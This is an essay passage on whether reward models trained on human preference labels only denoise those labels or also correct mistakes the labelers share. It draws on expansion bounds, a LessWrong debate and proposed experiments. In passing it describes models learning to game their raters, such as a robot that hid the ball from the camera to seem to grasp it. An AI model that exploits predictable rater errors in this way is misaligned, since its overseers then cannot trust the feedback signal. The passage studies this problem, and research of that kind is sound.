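Suppose there are 100 examples, 20 of them mislabeled, and c = 0.5. A student that gets every example right disagrees with only the 20 wrong labels. A student that repeats all 20 mistakes must also get at least 40 of the other 80 examples wrong, so it disagrees with at least 40 labels. Minimizing disagreement with the flawed labels therefore leads to the correct answers.

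Lang and colleagues' own bounds rest on weaker assumptions. The expansion condition doesn't have to hold for small groups of mistakes, and the student has to be consistent only on average. For example, if a random example and a random neighbor get different labels 2% of the time, then at least 80% of examples disagree with no more than a tenth of their neighbors. Earlier work required the student to give the same label to every neighbor, or something close to it.

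Lang and colleagues also explain coverage expansion, in which the student does well on examples that the teacher left unlabeled. Suppose the teacher is a rule that labels reviews containing "incredible" as positive and those containing "horrible" as negative, and skips the rest. A student that only counts words can fit these labels perfectly by learning the two words, but that gives it no way to classify other reviews. A student built on a pretrained language model can do much better, because a review without either word may resemble one that the rule labeled. Their explanation requires unlabeled examples to have enough correctly labeled neighbors.

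For reward models, the majority's choice serves as the teacher's label. Denoising brings the model closer to the majority, and pseudolabel correction would then bring it closer to the truth. If the model places trap pairs among ordinary ones, expansion holds and the majority's mistakes are hard to copy. If it groups the traps together because they share a confident tone, their neighbors are mostly other traps, c is close to zero, and the mistakes are easy to copy. Lang and colleagues prove that one can check expansion from a finite sample, and their limited experiments suggest that it holds on some real data. Running this check on pairs where experts had overruled a large panel would show which human mistakes a reward model might correct.

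### A dispute over systematic human errors

*And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, a dialogue Zack M. Davis published on the forum LessWrong in 2024, contains some of the most direct arguments about whether models copy their labelers' mistakes. Its optimist, Simplicia, grants that systematic errors in human ratings could teach an AI to game its training. But she points to Rolnick and colleagues' finding that a network can learn to recognize digits from 20 noisy labels for every correct one, provided the correct label is slightly more common than any particular wrong one. She asks why biased ratings would cause "death" rather than just a small loss of performance.

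A comment, apparently by the alignment researcher John Wentworth, replied with an item from Eliezer Yudkowsky's list of reasons to expect AI to be lethal. Yudkowsky argued that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors", so the best predictor of their ratings also predicts the errors. The commenter continued the argument in the voice of Doomimir, the dialogue's pessimist, and called a later installment "Wentworth-flavored".

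Davis replied with a distinction from a 2015 essay by Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher. A system that labels videos might predict what a person would say about each video, or it might recognize objects in much the way a person does. If a video showed text offering the viewer $100 to call it an apple, only the first kind of system would label it an apple for that reason. Davis thought it was a complicated empirical question which kind training produces, and that language models so far looked more like the second. Wentworth answered that a model could pick up simple regularities in raters' mistakes without understanding the raters completely. In one experiment, a robot learned to hold its hand between the camera and a ball so that people thought it had grasped the ball.

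Davis objected that the robot had learned from scratch, whereas language models get most of their abilities from text before any human rates their outputs. Wentworth thought this made the problem worse, since a model trained on internet text should be able to predict people's mistakes more easily. Prior knowledge can help a model recognize both the right answer and when people will miss it.

Another commenter, apparently Alex Turner (the comment mentions the writer's own 2022 post about training an AI to value diamonds), defended the optimistic side. He noted that networks generalize well under several kinds of label noise, even when the wrong labels favor easily confused classes. The commenter added that in the experiments by Burns and colleagues, larger students kept improving with the same teacher. On this view, systematic errors will do some damage but would not obviously lead to catastrophe.

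Wentworth countered that the noise experiments supported the pessimists. Rolnick and colleagues had kept the correct label at least as common as any wrong one, and accuracy fell from nearly 90% to around 50% when a wrong label became equally common. If people label 20% of images of the digit one as sevens, a network should learn to give "seven" a probability of about 20% for such images, so its top answer will still be "one", but it will be "seven" if people mislabel most of the images that way. A reply pointed out that accuracy in one graph fell well before a wrong label became as common as the correct one, which this account does not predict. A shortage of data, which noise makes worse, probably explains that.

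Wentworth is right about what the experiment can show. An error rate below 50% over the whole dataset doesn't keep a model from learning the labelers' errors when most people are wrong about a recognizable class of items. Another commenter explained this with a card game, roughly as follows. Every card in a deck should show 0, but someone has replaced a third of them with 1s. If the 1s are in random positions, the best prediction is always 0, and a model that learns to predict 0 will be right about every card in a clean deck. If every third card is a 1, a model can learn the pattern and will then get every third card of a clean deck wrong.

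The commenters also disagreed about how much of the remaining error in Burns and colleagues' experiments came from imitation. Wentworth made a rough estimate for the language tasks from the paper's graphs. The supervisor was right about 60% of the time, and the student agreed with about 90% of its right answers and about 70% of its wrong ones. Of all questions, the student was therefore wrong on 6% that the supervisor got right (10% of 60%) and 28% that the supervisor also got wrong (70% of 40%). Wentworth attributed the 28% to imitation and concluded that learning the supervisor's errors was already the main bottleneck, but warned that the analysis was quick.

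A third commenter replied that the estimate assumes the student would otherwise have answered all of those questions correctly. Some questions are hard for both models, and models trained in similar ways tend to make similar mistakes. When the student was no larger than its supervisor, the two gave very similar answers, but a model of that size would have missed most of the same questions even if it had been trained on correct labels. Measuring how much accuracy the student loses by imitating its supervisor requires comparing it with the same model trained on correct labels.

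On Wentworth's numbers, the student is right 66% of the time, 6 points more than its supervisor. Burns and colleagues found that GPT-4-class students with very weak supervisors typically recovered about half of the gap on such tasks. If this student did too, correct labels would have raised its accuracy to about 72%. The weak labels would then account for only 6 of its 34 points of error, and the other 28 would remain even with correct labels. For the weak labels to account for more than half of the error, correct labels would have had to raise its accuracy above 83%, meaning the student had recovered less than about a quarter of the gap.

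These numbers combine averages from different graphs, so they aren't conclusive, but they show that the answer depends on the task. Imitation was probably not the main bottleneck on tasks where students recovered half of the gap. In reward modeling, students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap, so most of the improvement possible with correct labels was lost. The third commenter also thought the best reason to doubt the optimistic results was the appendix experiment in which students copied easily predicted errors.

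Davis had cited an experiment in which Stiennon and colleagues trained summarizers so hard against a reward model that labelers came to dislike the results. Wentworth also pointed out that, because labelers judged the summaries, the experiment could show where the reward model departed from their preferences but not where those preferences were mistaken.

### Predictions that differ

The two readings predict different results when experiments judge the reward model by a better standard than the labelers' own choices. The table compares a model that only denoises with one that also corrects mistakes the labelers share.

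| Test | Denoising only | Also corrects shared mistakes | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with outside experts, compared with a large panel's | No higher than the panel's | Can be higher | Small panels were probably ahead of the model |
| Pairs where experts say the majority is wrong | Sides with experts less often than a labeler does | Sides with experts more often | No direct test with a panel of labelers |
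| Larger model, same labels | Improves overall but gets worse on these pairs | Improves on these pairs too | Overall improvement only |
| New material | Matches what labelers there would choose | Also matches experts where labelers are wrong | Matched labelers on news articles |

The first test needs a large panel. In the trap example, a model that perfectly copied the majority would beat a panel of three by about 8 points without correcting any shared mistakes. It would do no better than a panel of 25, so denoising alone would not explain a model beating a panel that large. Losing to a small panel is more informative than beating one, because it suggests that the model has not finished denoising. The summarization results suggest this, though the gap could be due to chance.

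Small panels would also distort the second test, which addresses the question most directly. Suppose researchers collected the pairs that a panel of three got wrong and counted how often the model was right on them. In the trap example, 44% of those pairs would be ordinary ones on which two or three labelers slipped. A model that copied the majority view among all labelers would get all of these right and appear to have corrected nearly half of the panel's mistakes. With a panel of 25, ordinary pairs would make up about 1% of the mistakes. The researchers would also need experts who could check the facts, since an expert's slip would look like an error by the majority.

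Nobody ran this test in the founding studies, and no panel judged the three pairs on which Bai and colleagues' preference model was confidently wrong. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* examined models on items that a panel got wrong, but those models were not trained on the panel's answers.

A larger model trained on the same labels should improve overall under either explanation, so researchers would have to measure accuracy on the trap pairs separately. Suppose a small model matches the majority on 80% of the trap pairs and 80% of the other pairs, and a larger model matches it on 95% of both. Overall accuracy rises from 68% to 77%, but accuracy on the trap pairs falls from 20% to 5%. If the larger model were correcting shared mistakes, accuracy on the trap pairs would rise.

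Burns and colleagues found that larger students copied fewer of their supervisor's mistakes, which suggests that students can correct those mistakes, but this may not hold for human supervisors. One commenter under *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players* suggested that if developers stop training at the right moment, performance would probably level off as students grow rather than decline, because stronger students would have to stop earlier to avoid learning the errors. This depends on how quickly models learn the task compared with how quickly they learn the mistakes, and researchers could measure both on preference data.

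Transfer to new material has been tested the most. The summarization study tested its reward models on news articles, and Le and colleagues trained theirs on one preference dataset and tested them on another. But both studies scored the models by how well they matched people's choices on the new material, so a model would have lost points for correcting those people's mistakes. A more useful experiment would train the reward model on subjects its labelers know well, then test it on subjects where most of them mistake polished wrong answers for right ones but experts can identify the right answer.

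If denoising itself depends on prior knowledge, two models of the same size that learn from the same labels should remove different mistakes depending on what they learned beforehand. There is some evidence for this. In reward modeling, Burns and colleagues' students recovered more of the gap after training on the text of the replies alone. That text contained no information about anyone's preferences, so the training must have helped by changing how the student represented the replies. The result does not show whether such training would also help with mistakes that most people make.
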